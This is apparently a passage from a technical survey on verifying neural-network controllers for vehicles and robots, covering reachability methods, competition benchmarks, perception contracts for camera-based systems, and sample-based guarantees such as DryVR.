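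Zonotopes avoid most of this error. A zonotope is a set described by a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Here we can write x = a, where a is such a factor. Over this range, ReLU(x) is always within 0.25 of the line 0.5x + 0.25. Using a similar line for the other neuron, the program gets u = −a + 0.5b, where b is a new factor that covers the errors of both lines. The next state is then

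x + 0.1u = 0.9a + 0.05b,

which is at most 0.95 in size. The tube shrinks because x and u share the factor a, so the program can't combine a positive x with the command for a negative one.

Kochdumper and colleagues use curves instead of lines, which leads to sets called polynomial zonotopes. In this example, the parabola given by their simple formula for ReLU halves the error:

| What the program uses | Largest \|x\| after 1 period (m) | After 20 periods (m) |
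|---|---|---|
| Separate ranges for x and u | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Zonotope | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.925 | 0.21 |
| Exact calculation | 0.9 | 0.12 |

Splitting the starting set can also reduce the error. If x is between 0 and 1, neither neuron crosses its kink, so both are exactly linear and the error disappears. Larger networks have too many kinks to split at all of them, so programs try to choose the splits that tighten the bounds most.

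A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. Wang and colleagues write the state at each moment as a polynomial in the starting state and time. In the parking example, the polynomial would be close to 0.9 times the starting position after one period and 0.81 times after two. This preserves the state's dependence on the starting state over many periods. The method works well for large starting sets and strongly nonlinear motion, but the polynomials take a lot of computation when there are many variables.

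Many verification programs combine an existing tool for neural networks with one for differential equations. The link between state and command can get lost when one tool passes its result to the other. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) avoids this by using one representation for both the network and the dynamics of a discrete-time system.

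### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition between verification programs, with a category for neural-network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the latest results, in which four programs attempted 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks require the system to avoid an unsafe set, and others require it to reach a goal by a deadline. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the programs took on some of them:

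| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
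| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but CORA took about 180 times as long to verify one as the other. The one it verified faster had been trained on sets of states instead of single states. So a network's training method can matter more for verification than its size.

No program solved the docking benchmark, in which the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The margin for error is also very small, since at one corner of the starting set the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s. JuliaReach succeeded when the range of starting velocities was halved. CORA had a more serious problem, since its computed set grew out of control even though its simulations looked stable.

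Verifying a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart was also difficult. The controller updates 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 control periods, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. CORA proved that the controller works, but only after each starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original set's volume.

Some of the results depend heavily on details of the model. Three programs proved that a pendulum controller meets its specification when it holds each command for 0.05 seconds. The fourth program, immrax, can only model a controller that updates continuously, and it found that the same controller fails under that condition. In an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, pilots may respond to an instruction with several different accelerations, but the competition allows programs to assume one fixed way of choosing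 among them. A proof that relies on this assumption doesn't cover pilots who choose differently.

The programs solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach, for example, verified a double pendulum in 14 minutes, down from 40.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested a newer program, CLIPPER, on the previous year's benchmarks, simplified by replacing continuous motion with discrete time steps. CLIPPER treats the network and the equations of motion as one computation, and can split either a neuron's input range or the set of states at any time step. It produced results for ten of the 12 benchmarks, while CORA, the next best, produced results for eight. CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold in the simplified version, and computed reachable sets for the four benchmarks whose specifications appear to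 be false. Neither program solved the quadrotor or docking problems.

Replacing continuous motion with discrete steps can change whether a specification holds. Three of the four specifications that Akinwande and colleagues list as false had been proved true for continuous motion in the competition, so a proof for discrete steps doesn't necessarily apply to the original system.

CLIPPER also handles rotating sets poorly. Like Verse, it represents the set of states at each time step as a box, which includes some unreachable states, and these build up as the vehicle turns. On the unicycle benchmark, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while CORA, which uses zonotopes, took 13.

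### A racing car with lidar

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried to verify a small autonomous racing car, the F1/10, and then drove it. The car had to get around a right-angled corner in a corridor without coming within 0.3 m of a wall. Its four state variables were two position coordinates, speed and heading, and its top speed was about 2.4 m/s.

The network took distance readings from a lidar, a laser range sensor, and chose a steering angle 10 times a second. In a corridor with known walls, each reading can be calculated from the car's position and heading, so the closed loop still had a known model. Ivanov and colleagues trained several versions of the network with reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The reward penalised sharp steering on the straights, partly because smoother controllers are easier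 to verify.

The verification program Verisig converts a network with smooth activation functions into a hybrid system and passes the whole loop to the reachability tool Flow*. In one case study, a car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range, and the proof had to cover the next 7 seconds. To keep the computed tube of reachable states narrow, the researchers split the range into pieces 0.1 to 0.5 cm wide and verified each one separately.

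With 21 lidar beams, Verisig verified seven of 12 controllers, and each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. With 41 beams, it verified 98 of 100 pieces for a network with two layers of 64 neurons, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped the other two after 24 hours. It didn't finish with a larger network or with 61 beams, and the real sensor has 1,081.

The network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time. Most of the difficulty came from the lidar model. When the car's position is uncertain, a beam near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the program has to follow both possibilities. A beam almost parallel to a wall is also difficult, because a tiny change in heading changes the measured distance a lot.

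Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car 10 times with each of the 12 controllers in two versions of the corridor. In one, they had covered most of the reflective surfaces. Adding up their results gives the following:

| Controllers | Runs without a crash, reflections covered | Runs without a crash, ordinary corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 (91%) | 47 of 70 (67%) |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 (90%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

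According to the proofs, the verified controllers should never have crashed, but one crashed in all 10 runs in the ordinary corridor. The lidar model assumed that every beam returns the distance to the nearest wall. In reality, a beam that hits a shiny surface can bounce away, and the sensor then reports open space. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced similar crashes in simulation by removing five beams near the corner, but they couldn't train a controller that coped with the missing beams.

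They describe the proofs as strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the reflections were covered, but the controllers without a proof did about as well. Some of these may also have been safe in the model, although Verisig couldn't prove it.

Later work with the same car focused on the sensor. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds random noise to each of 21 simulated beams, and *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses real scans with missing reflections. A later paper also titled *Case Study* (2024) uses POLAR-Express to compute the reachtube of a small wheeled robot with a neural controller and a lidar while the robot is moving.

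### Barrier certificates for a docking controller

Unlike these reachtubes, a barrier certificate has no time limit, and a program only has to check one control period at a time. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* for a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another without breaking a speed limit.

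Their certificate V is itself a neural network. Besides keeping the spacecraft out of the unsafe set, it has to show that the spacecraft eventually docks. The conditions are:

- V ≤ 1 at every starting state.
- V is slightly above 1, or higher, at every unsafe state.
- From any state with V ≤ 1 outside the docking region, V falls by at least 10⁻⁷ in the next time step.

Since V keeps falling, the spacecraft can't reach an unsafe state. V also has a lowest possible value, so it can't fall forever, and the spacecraft must eventually reach the docking region. The proof covers the state at each time step, but not the motion between steps.

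Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and certificate together in a loop like FOSSIL's, with Marabou as the verifier. After each counterexample, they added nearby states to the training data.

They ran each test five times, with a limit of 12 hours per run. The basic method succeeded only once, for starting positions within 1 m of the target along each axis. It worked for distances of up to 3 m when they fixed the values of V in the docking region and unsafe set in advance, so that the network had less to learn.

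To cover more distant starting positions, they trained several controllers, each with its own certificate. The first controller takes the spacecraft from a small region to the target. The next starts from a larger region and only has to reach states that the first certificate covers, and so on. With five stages, they verified starting positions up to 11 m away in under six hours. The competition's docking problem starts at 70 m or more along each axis.

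The controller had two layers of 20 neurons, partly because Mandal and colleagues looked for the smallest networks for which the training and verification loop would finish in a reasonable time. In earlier simulations without any proof, a network with two layers of 64 neurons had obeyed the speed limit in all 4,000 runs. Mandal and colleagues also retrained the controller until the proof worked, so their results don't show that the same method could verify an already trained controller.

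### The gap in network size

Each network in the 2026 competition had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The quadrotor's network has about 9,300 trained parameters. π0.5, the robot-arm controller that Wilkinson and colleagues combined with a safety filter, has billions, so it is over 100,000 times as large. Akinwande and colleagues say that the best current programs can't handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion found in autonomous vehicles and robots.

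Verification programs can analyse much larger networks in isolation than in a control loop. To verify that an isolated network gives acceptable outputs for a given set of inputs, a program has to bound its outputs only once. In a loop, the bounds from one control period become the inputs to the next. Mandal and colleagues' spacecraft typically took at least 50 steps to dock, so a direct proof would have to analyse 50 linked copies of the network.

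The number of neurons is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the racing-car tests, Verisig verified some networks with 128 neurons per layer faster than others with 64, and Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small one whose output changes sharply with its inputs. Training networks to be smoother might therefore extend these methods to larger controllers. But π0.5 also takes camera images as input, and there is no formula for computing an image from the state, as there is for the racing car's lidar readings.

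## Learned perception: no equation from the scene to the image

A controller that works from camera images puts an unknown function inside the control loop. The image depends on the state x and on surroundings e, such as lighting, weather and road markings. If p(x, e) is the image and k is the network that turns it into a command, the closed loop is

dx/dt = f(x, k(p(x, e))).

Even if we know f exactly and have every weight of k, the closed loop isn't a known model, because we have no usable equation for p. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) point out that engineers may not know all the conditions that affect an image, or how each one changes the pixels. They conclude that trying to prove anything mathematically about p makes no sense.

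We could try to avoid p by proving that the controller behaves well on every image it might receive. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for an aircraft taxiing down a runway, this would mean defining every set of pixel values that looks like a runway. The paper's images have only 128 pixels, but splitting each pixel's range in two would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells to check. Existing tools can prove that adding a little noise to one image barely changes a network's output, but these proofs don't cover a change in lighting or a skid mark.

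Researchers have instead replaced p, or p and the perception network together, with something a program can analyse. The proof then applies to the real system only as far as the replacement matches what it replaced.

### Bounding the error in the estimate

In many camera-based systems, a perception network estimates a few numbers, such as the gap to the car ahead, and an ordinary controller uses them. If we can bound the error in these estimates, we don't need an equation for the image.

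Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built such a bound into a safety filter. An ordinary filter requires ∇h · f + ∇h · g u + αh ≥ 0, but if it has only an estimate of the state, it may calculate all three terms wrongly. Suppose the estimate is off by at most ε, and let L₁, L₂ and L₃ be the Lipschitz constants of ∇h · f, ∇h · g and αh. The sum is then off by at most ε(L₁ + L₂|u| + L₃), so the filter requires

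∇h · f + ∇h · g u + αh ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂|u| + L₃),

with the left side calculated from the estimate.

Suppose the car's speed is known exactly but its gap estimate may be off by up to 3 m. Only the third term depends on the gap, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 when α = 1, so the acceleration limit becomes 8(h − 3)/v − 8. At 20 m/s and an estimated gap of 42 m, this lowers the limit from −2 to −3.2 m/s². If the speed were also uncertain, the term with |u| would matter too, because the effect of a command on h depends on the speed.

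The definition assumes that commands can be arbitrarily large. With real brakes, the filter can run out of feasible commands earlier than before. At an estimated gap of 28 m, it requires braking at 8.8 m/s², which the car can't achieve.

Dean and colleagues tested the robust filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. A model trained on 800 images estimated the Segway's position and pitch from the view of a fixed virtual camera. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust one, which was designed for errors of up to 0.2. However, the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants from slopes between grid points, and such estimates can be too low.

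The theory assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one state and that the same state always produces the same image. A simulation with a fixed camera and light source can nearly meet these assumptions, but outdoors the image also depends on the weather.

The bound ε has to come from data. In Dean and colleagues' model of learning error, part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training images taken near a state, so halving that part takes four times as many images. They recommend collecting more images in the states where the filter can tolerate the least error.

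### Perception contracts

One bound for all states can be wasteful, because a detector may be accurate at 10 m and poor at 60 m, or may consistently overestimate. A perception contract is a function M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of estimates that the controller might receive. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state and environment that the contract covers, the real perception system's estimate is in M(x).
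- **Correctness:** the system stays safe whenever the controller receives estimates from M(x), whichever ones they are.

Since M is a formula, a program can use the methods for known models to prove correctness. Conformance depends on the real camera and network, so engineers can only test it.

Suppose the contract for the braking car is that the estimated gap is always within 3 m of the true one. At 20 m/s the car needs a true gap of at least 27 m, so the estimate must be at least 30 m. An estimate of 30 m could also mean a true gap of 33 m, in which case the car brakes 6 m earlier than necessary. A contract can also describe a bias. If the detector always reads between 1 and 3 m too short, a reading of 26 m is enough.

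Hsieh and colleagues fitted contracts to LaneNet, a lane-detection network, in a simulated electric vehicle. They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into cells and collected at least 300 images for each. In each cell, they used linear regression to find the centre of M(x), then an optimiser to find the largest radius around it for which the vehicle's tracking error could never increase at the next step. A separate program checked the result against the controller's C code.

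This method guarantees correctness, but it still has to be checked how many of LaneNet's real estimates fall inside the contract. With the finest division, over 90% did in several cells, but very few did where the vehicle was already centred and pointing straight ahead. Only a perfect estimate can guarantee that the error won't increase from that position, so low scores there reflect the strictness of the requirement more than any danger.

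Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues later synthesised contracts automatically for a lane-tracking vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows (*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, 2023).

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, worked in the opposite order. They made M(x) large enough to contain a chosen share of the sampled estimates, then used Verse to check whether the resulting reachtube was safe. If it wasn't, their program split the starting set and removed the lighting or fog conditions that caused the worst errors. They tested this on a simulated aircraft landing, using the real perception code, and on a simulated drone flying through gates:

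| Test | Estimates inside the contract | Safe runs in covered conditions | Safe runs in other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing | 92.4% | 30 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Drone racing | 72.4% | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The program also found unexpected problems. For example, the aircraft's detector failed in normal ambient light when the sun was at certain angles, because glare hid the runway's features.

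These results don't prove that the real perception code is safe, because the safety theorem requires every estimate to be inside the contract. In the 30 safe landings, an average of 14 estimates per landing fell outside it, and one aircraft briefly left the computed reachtube. Establishing with 99.9% confidence that 90% of estimates fall inside the contract, to within one percentage point, takes about 34,000 samples. Reducing that margin to a tenth of a point takes 100 times as many.

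### Fog that the data did not contain

Suppose engineers fitted the car's 3 m contract in clear weather, and in thick fog the detector overestimates the distance by 15 m. At 20 m/s, the car starts braking when the reading falls to 30 m. The true gap is then only 15 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. The correctness proof is still valid, but it covers only estimates within 3 m of the truth. Collecting more clear-weather images would not have revealed the problem. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees make sense only if the conditions in use follow the same distribution as the samples.

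If the engineers have data from fog, they can widen the contract. Allowing an error of up to 15 m raises the required reading at 20 m/s to 42 m. A wider contract doesn't help if the detector misses the obstacle.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used contracts while the car was driving. Their program takes an estimate, works out which true states could have produced it, and gives the controller the riskiest one. With the 3 m contract, the program would give the controller 27 m for a reading of 30 m.

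They tested this in 54 simulated scenarios with three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception. With learned perception, it was safe in all nine clear-weather scenarios but unsafe in all 45 with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe and increased the time to finish them by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set the program predicted, so the theorem's main assumption failed.

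Whether the correction worked also depended on the controller. It worked in all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one controller, 12 with another and six with the third, though all three used the same perception networks. So a slightly wrong contract may be harmless with one controller and dangerous with another.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended perception contracts from safety to stability and used them to find the range of environmental conditions in which a vision-based landing system remains stable.

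### A generative network in place of the camera

Another option is to train a network to produce the images. Katz and colleagues did this for the taxiing aircraft, whose state is its distance from the centreline and its heading error. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the state plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.

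Connecting the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. A program can then bound the network's output and follow sets of states around the control loop, as it would for a controller that reads the state directly.

Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if its heading error is reasonably small. The aircraft gets close to the centreline within 16 seconds if it starts with a heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead.

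The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. They note that an exact match is unlikely, so strictly speaking the proof may not cover even the training images. Nor does it cover other weather or times of day.

The images were also very simple. Katz and colleagues reduced them from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale to make verification practical, according to Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

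In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) verified an emergency braking controller for a vehicle much like our braking car. The vehicle starts up to 60 m from an obstacle at up to 30 m/s and can brake at up to 7.93 m/s². A perception network estimates the gap from a 32 × 32 image, and the controller updates its braking command 20 times a second.

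They tested their program with an existing greyscale GAN and with a new colour image generator of their own. The extra inputs to the new generator stand for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of meaningless numbers. It also reproduced unseen images more accurately than a GAN with 130 times as many parameters. The table shows the results for 10,000 cells of starting states:

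| Image generator | Verified by | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Most of the failures were unavoidable, because even full braking from the start would be too late in about 32% of the starting area.

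For the colour results, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one that is easier to verify. In a separate test with a limit of 10 GPU-hours, their program verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. However, the original was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the simpler one.

Both generators were trained on simulated images, and no theorem relates their output to that of a real camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) simplifies verification by using a generator that produces exactly one image per state, but its proof doesn't cover variation between images of the same state.

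### Cameras and scenes with known geometry

If we know an object's shape, geometry gives us part of the missing equation. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an obstacle 1.8 m wide appears 1,800/d pixels wide at a distance of d metres, which is 60 pixels at 30 m and 67 at 27 m.

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) used this kind of perspective geometry to relate an aircraft's position to the image of a runway. It combined the geometric model with the landing controller's network so that existing neural-network verifiers could analyse both together. Li, Yang and colleagues say this approach gives strong guarantees, but that building the model takes expertise and each model suits only one application. Perspective geometry also doesn't describe glare, fog or a worn runway marking.

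A rendered scene can include much more detail. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) works with Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as many soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. For a continuous range of camera positions, it computes lower and upper bounds on each pixel's value. If our car is between 27 and 30 m from the obstacle, for example, about three columns of pixels on each side could show either the obstacle or the background, so their bounds must include both. The bounds can become very loose when the method can't determine which of several overlapping blobs is in front.

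*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) passes pixel bounds of this kind through a controller and the equations of motion to bound the future states. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) instead starts from an image of a known target and computes bounds on the camera's position and orientation. This could supply the error bound that a robust filter needs without relying on sampled errors, provided the models of the camera and target are right.

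For splats, the remaining assumption is that the rendered scene matches the real one. A program can bound every image of a splatted street, but those bounds don't cover a pedestrian who wasn't in the original photographs. *QuantileGS* (2026) bounds the errors in rendered colours statistically, an approach covered in the next section.

### Policies with no intermediate estimate

Perception contracts and error bounds both need an estimate to compare with the true value. An end-to-end driving policy maps images directly to steering and braking, so it may never produce an estimate of the gap. The same applies to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Its activations may contain information about distance, but nobody has specified which ones encode it or what values they should take.

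We could write a contract for the commands instead. For the braking car, it might require full braking whenever the true gap is 27 m or less at 20 m/s. But a robot arm may have many acceptable movements in the same position, depending on its instructions, so deciding which commands the contract should allow is much harder. If the policy breaks such a contract, we also can't tell from the command alone whether the error was in the distance estimate or the choice of action.

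An image generator doesn't need an intermediate estimate, so in principle it could still stand in for the camera, but the obstacle is the size of the policy. Akinwande and colleagues verified only 10 cells in 10 GPU-hours with a perception network of 1.7 million parameters, far fewer than π0.5 has.

Training a policy to behave safely doesn't solve this. *VLSA* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a penalty to weigh against other goals, not as a limit the robot must obey. *Pre-VLA* (2026) adds a second network that checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out, but that network would need its own proof.

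*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) calls verifying end-to-end policies of this kind infeasible with current tools and proposes splitting the policy in two. A large module turns the image and instruction into a short list of numbers. A separate action module uses these numbers and readings from a simpler sensor, such as lidar distances, to choose the action. The large module can help decide which object to approach, while the action module has the distance measurements it needs to avoid a collision. The safety-critical part is then small enough to analyse.

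Wilkinson and colleagues' filter for π0.5 similarly relies on a separate map of nearby obstacles, and engineers could write a contract for the accuracy of that map. These designs work for safety rules about distance or position. A lidar can't detect whether a traffic light is red, so a proof that a car stops at red lights would still depend on the camera.

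## Learning the bound or the certificate from simulations and data

With only a black-box simulator, a program can't bound the Jacobian over whole regions, so the earlier ways of computing a discrepancy function don't work. It can instead learn a discrepancy function or a barrier certificate from samples. This lets it analyse many more systems, but what it learns may be wrong for states that nobody sampled.

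### How DryVR learns a discrepancy function

DryVR, a program Fan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the rules for switching between modes as known and the motion within each mode as a black box. The user describes the switches with a graph in which each node is a mode, such as "cruise" or "brake", and each arrow has a range of times when the switch can happen. The graph has no loops, so every run has a limited number of switches.

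In each mode, DryVR looks for a discrepancy function of the form

β = |x − x′| · Ke^(γt).

To find K and γ, it simulates the mode from random starting states and compares the runs in pairs. If D(t) is the distance between two runs at time t, then D(t) must be at most D(0) · Ke^(γt). Taking logarithms gives

ln(D(t)/D(0)) ≤ γt + ln K.

The right-hand side is a straight line in t, with slope γ and height ln K at t = 0. Each pair of runs gives one point for each sampled time, and DryVR needs a line with all these points on or below it. A solver can find one quickly by linear programming. DryVR picks a line as low as possible at the final time, because a lower line gives a thinner tube.

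For the first 2 seconds of the car's braking, K = 1.2 and γ = 0.35 would work for every possible pair. They limit the growth in distance to a factor of 2.42, which is very close to the true worst case of 2.41 and tighter than the 2.72 we got from the matrix measure. But DryVR fits its line only to the sampled pairs. The line touches the highest sampled point at the final time, so any unsampled pair that spreads slightly more by then will break the bound.

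When a single line fits badly, DryVR can use a different slope γ for each stretch of time. It makes each stretch as long as possible while keeping γ below 2, because Fan and colleagues found that steeper slopes gave very wide tubes.

Once it has β, DryVR works through the graph one mode at a time, simulating, widening and splitting as described earlier. Fan and colleagues also proved rules for reusing results. For example, under certain conditions, a proof for one pass through a graph covers any number of repeated passes.

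They tested DryVR on a laptop, using Simulink models as the black boxes. In the traffic scenarios, the vehicles must not get too close to each other. In the engine scenario, the ratio of air to fuel must settle within a narrow range, such as 14.6 to 14.8 after 4 seconds in normal mode. For each traffic scenario, they chose one set of starting positions that turned out to be safe and one that didn't:

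| Scenario | Time to report "safe" (s) | Time to report "unsafe" (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Merging behind another car | 55.0 | 38.7 |
| Overtaking | 208.4 | 152.5 |
| Overtaking with a third car ahead | 197.6 | 21.3 |
| Engine (powertrain) | 217.4 | not tested |
| Automatic transmission | 109.2 | not tested |

DryVR first tries some random runs and reports "unsafe" if one enters the unsafe set. That answer, unlike "safe", doesn't depend on the learned bound.

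### Samples show only that violations are rare

The soundness theorem for DryVR assumes that every β the tool learns is a true discrepancy function, so β must bound the distance between every pair of trajectories. An early version of the paper introduced this theorem as a "probabilistic soundness guarantee", but the published version dropped the phrase.

Fan and colleagues tested each learned bound on 1,000 new runs, comparing every pair of runs at every time step. Bounds learned from more than 10 runs were correct for 96% of these comparisons, and bounds learned from more than 20 runs were correct for over 99.9%.

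A figure like 99.9% can hide a serious problem. If one run in 1,000 behaved differently from all the others, it would appear in only 0.2% of the pairs. If the simulated brakes malfunction for 1% of starting speeds, 20 random runs have an 82% chance of missing the malfunction.

Fan and colleagues give (1/ε) ln(1/δ) as the number of samples needed to be 1 − δ confident that less than a fraction ε of all points lie above the line, which is 461 if ε and δ are both 0.01. This number is too low because the proof treats the line as fixed before sampling. If more than a fraction ε of points lie above such a line, k independent samples all miss those points with probability at most (1 − ε)^k. But DryVR chooses its line after seeing the samples, so that none of them lies above it.

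The formula would be right if DryVR fitted only K and someone had fixed γ beforehand. For two fitted parameters and independent samples, the standard bound on the chance of failure is

(1 − ε)^k + kε(1 − ε)^(k−1).

This is the probability that at most one of k samples falls in a region of probability ε. With 461 samples it is 5.5% instead of the intended 1%, and reaching 1% takes about 660 samples. The published version of the paper has the same formula and proof.

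A bigger problem is that the points aren't independent. Twenty runs of 1,000 time steps give 190 pairs and 190,000 points, but only 20 independent starting states. To get independent samples, we can use each run in only one pair and count the whole pair as one sample, so 660 samples require about 1,320 runs. With twenty runs, we get only ten samples and could conclude, with 99% confidence, that at most about half of all pairs break the bound.

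Even that conclusion isn't quite what verification requires, because DryVR widens a tube around particular simulated runs, while the sampling argument covers pairs of starting states chosen at random. A bound that holds for 99% of random pairs could still fail for most pairs that include the starting state of a particular simulated run.

The chance of error also adds up over modes. The graph for the overtaking scenario has 12 nodes, and DryVR learns at least one β for each. If it learns 12 βs and each has a 1% chance of being worse than intended, the chance that at least one is worse than intended could be as high as 12%.

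In *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020), Xue, Zhang and colleagues criticised DryVR for not measuring how well trajectories obey the learned β. They argued that the method gives no quantitative statement about safety if β isn't valid. This criticism is fair, since the soundness theorem no longer applies if β fails for even one pair of trajectories.

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which describes a result that, with high confidence, is wrong in only a small fraction of cases. Xue and colleagues fit a formula for the system's output, plus an error band around it, to data from random starting states and times. With m fitted parameters, their method needs

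(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

samples. For m = 2 and the same ε and δ as before, that is about 1,320, twice as many as the sharper bound requires. Extra confidence is cheap, because δ appears only inside the logarithm. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in ten billion raises the number to only about 5,000. The result is a direct statement about how often the system leaves the band, although it assumes measurements without noise.

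### Later methods for black boxes

Sun and Mitra's *NeuReach* uses simulations to train a neural network that predicts the reachable set itself. The network covers a whole family of starting sets, so a vehicle could use it for planning or monitoring while moving.

Bogomolov, Gomes and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability analysis of FMI models using data-driven dynamic sensitivity*, note that such networks need retraining for each new system. They worked with black-box models that follow the Functional Mock-up Interface, an industry standard that more than 150 simulation tools support. Some of these models can provide partial derivatives even though their equations are hidden. Derivatives along a simulated run can be used to calculate how sensitive that run is to its starting state. This scales better than the group's earlier method, which estimated a Lipschitz constant by comparing runs from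 slightly different starting states. They also say that DryVR gives a probabilistic guarantee if users follow its sample-size formula, but the formula doesn't support that guarantee.

Some papers call results "guaranteed" even though they depend on a maximum taken over samples. Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability*, planned manoeuvres for a model car that drifts into a parking space and for a small boat. They trained a network to predict each vehicle's path, then added a margin equal to the largest prediction error in a set of sampled runs. The guarantee holds only if this margin covers the true error, which they explicitly assume.

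### Barrier certificates from sampled states

A program can look for a barrier certificate in a similar way. In the scenario approach, it draws random states, observes the next state from each, and searches for a B that satisfies the barrier conditions at every sampled state. With high confidence, the conditions then fail on at most a small fraction ε of all states. Samari and colleagues point out that this conclusion is probabilistic even if the system is deterministic.

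A barrier can be useless even if its condition fails at only a small fraction of states. Suppose B can increase at only 1% of states, but every trajectory passes through them. Every trajectory might then cross the boundary.

A Lipschitz constant can solve this problem. Suppose a barrier condition has the form q(x) ≤ 0, where q has Lipschitz constant L. The program requires the stricter condition q(x) ≤ −Lr at the samples, for some distance r. If the original condition failed at any state, the stricter one would fail at every state within r of it. With n state variables, scaled so that the region is a unit cube, those states make up roughly a fraction rⁿ of the region. The samples show that the stricter condition fails on at most a fraction ε of the region, so setting r to about ε^(1/n) rules out any violation of the original condition.

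*Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses this margin to obtain a certificate that is valid at every state, with a chosen level of confidence. The remaining uncertainty comes from the chance that the samples were unrepresentative. The car's original barrier leaves no room for such a margin.

If we want the certificate to hold everywhere, the number of random samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of points in a grid does. To get r = 0.1, ε has to be 0.01 for two variables and 0.000001 for six. By Xue and colleagues' formula, a quadratic B then needs about 2,100 samples for two variables and 65 million for six.

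The guarantee also depends on L. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) requires an upper bound on L, but notes that for a quadratic B this bound depends on the coefficients of B, which cannot be found without the bound. As an alternative, the paper estimates L with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in the samples.

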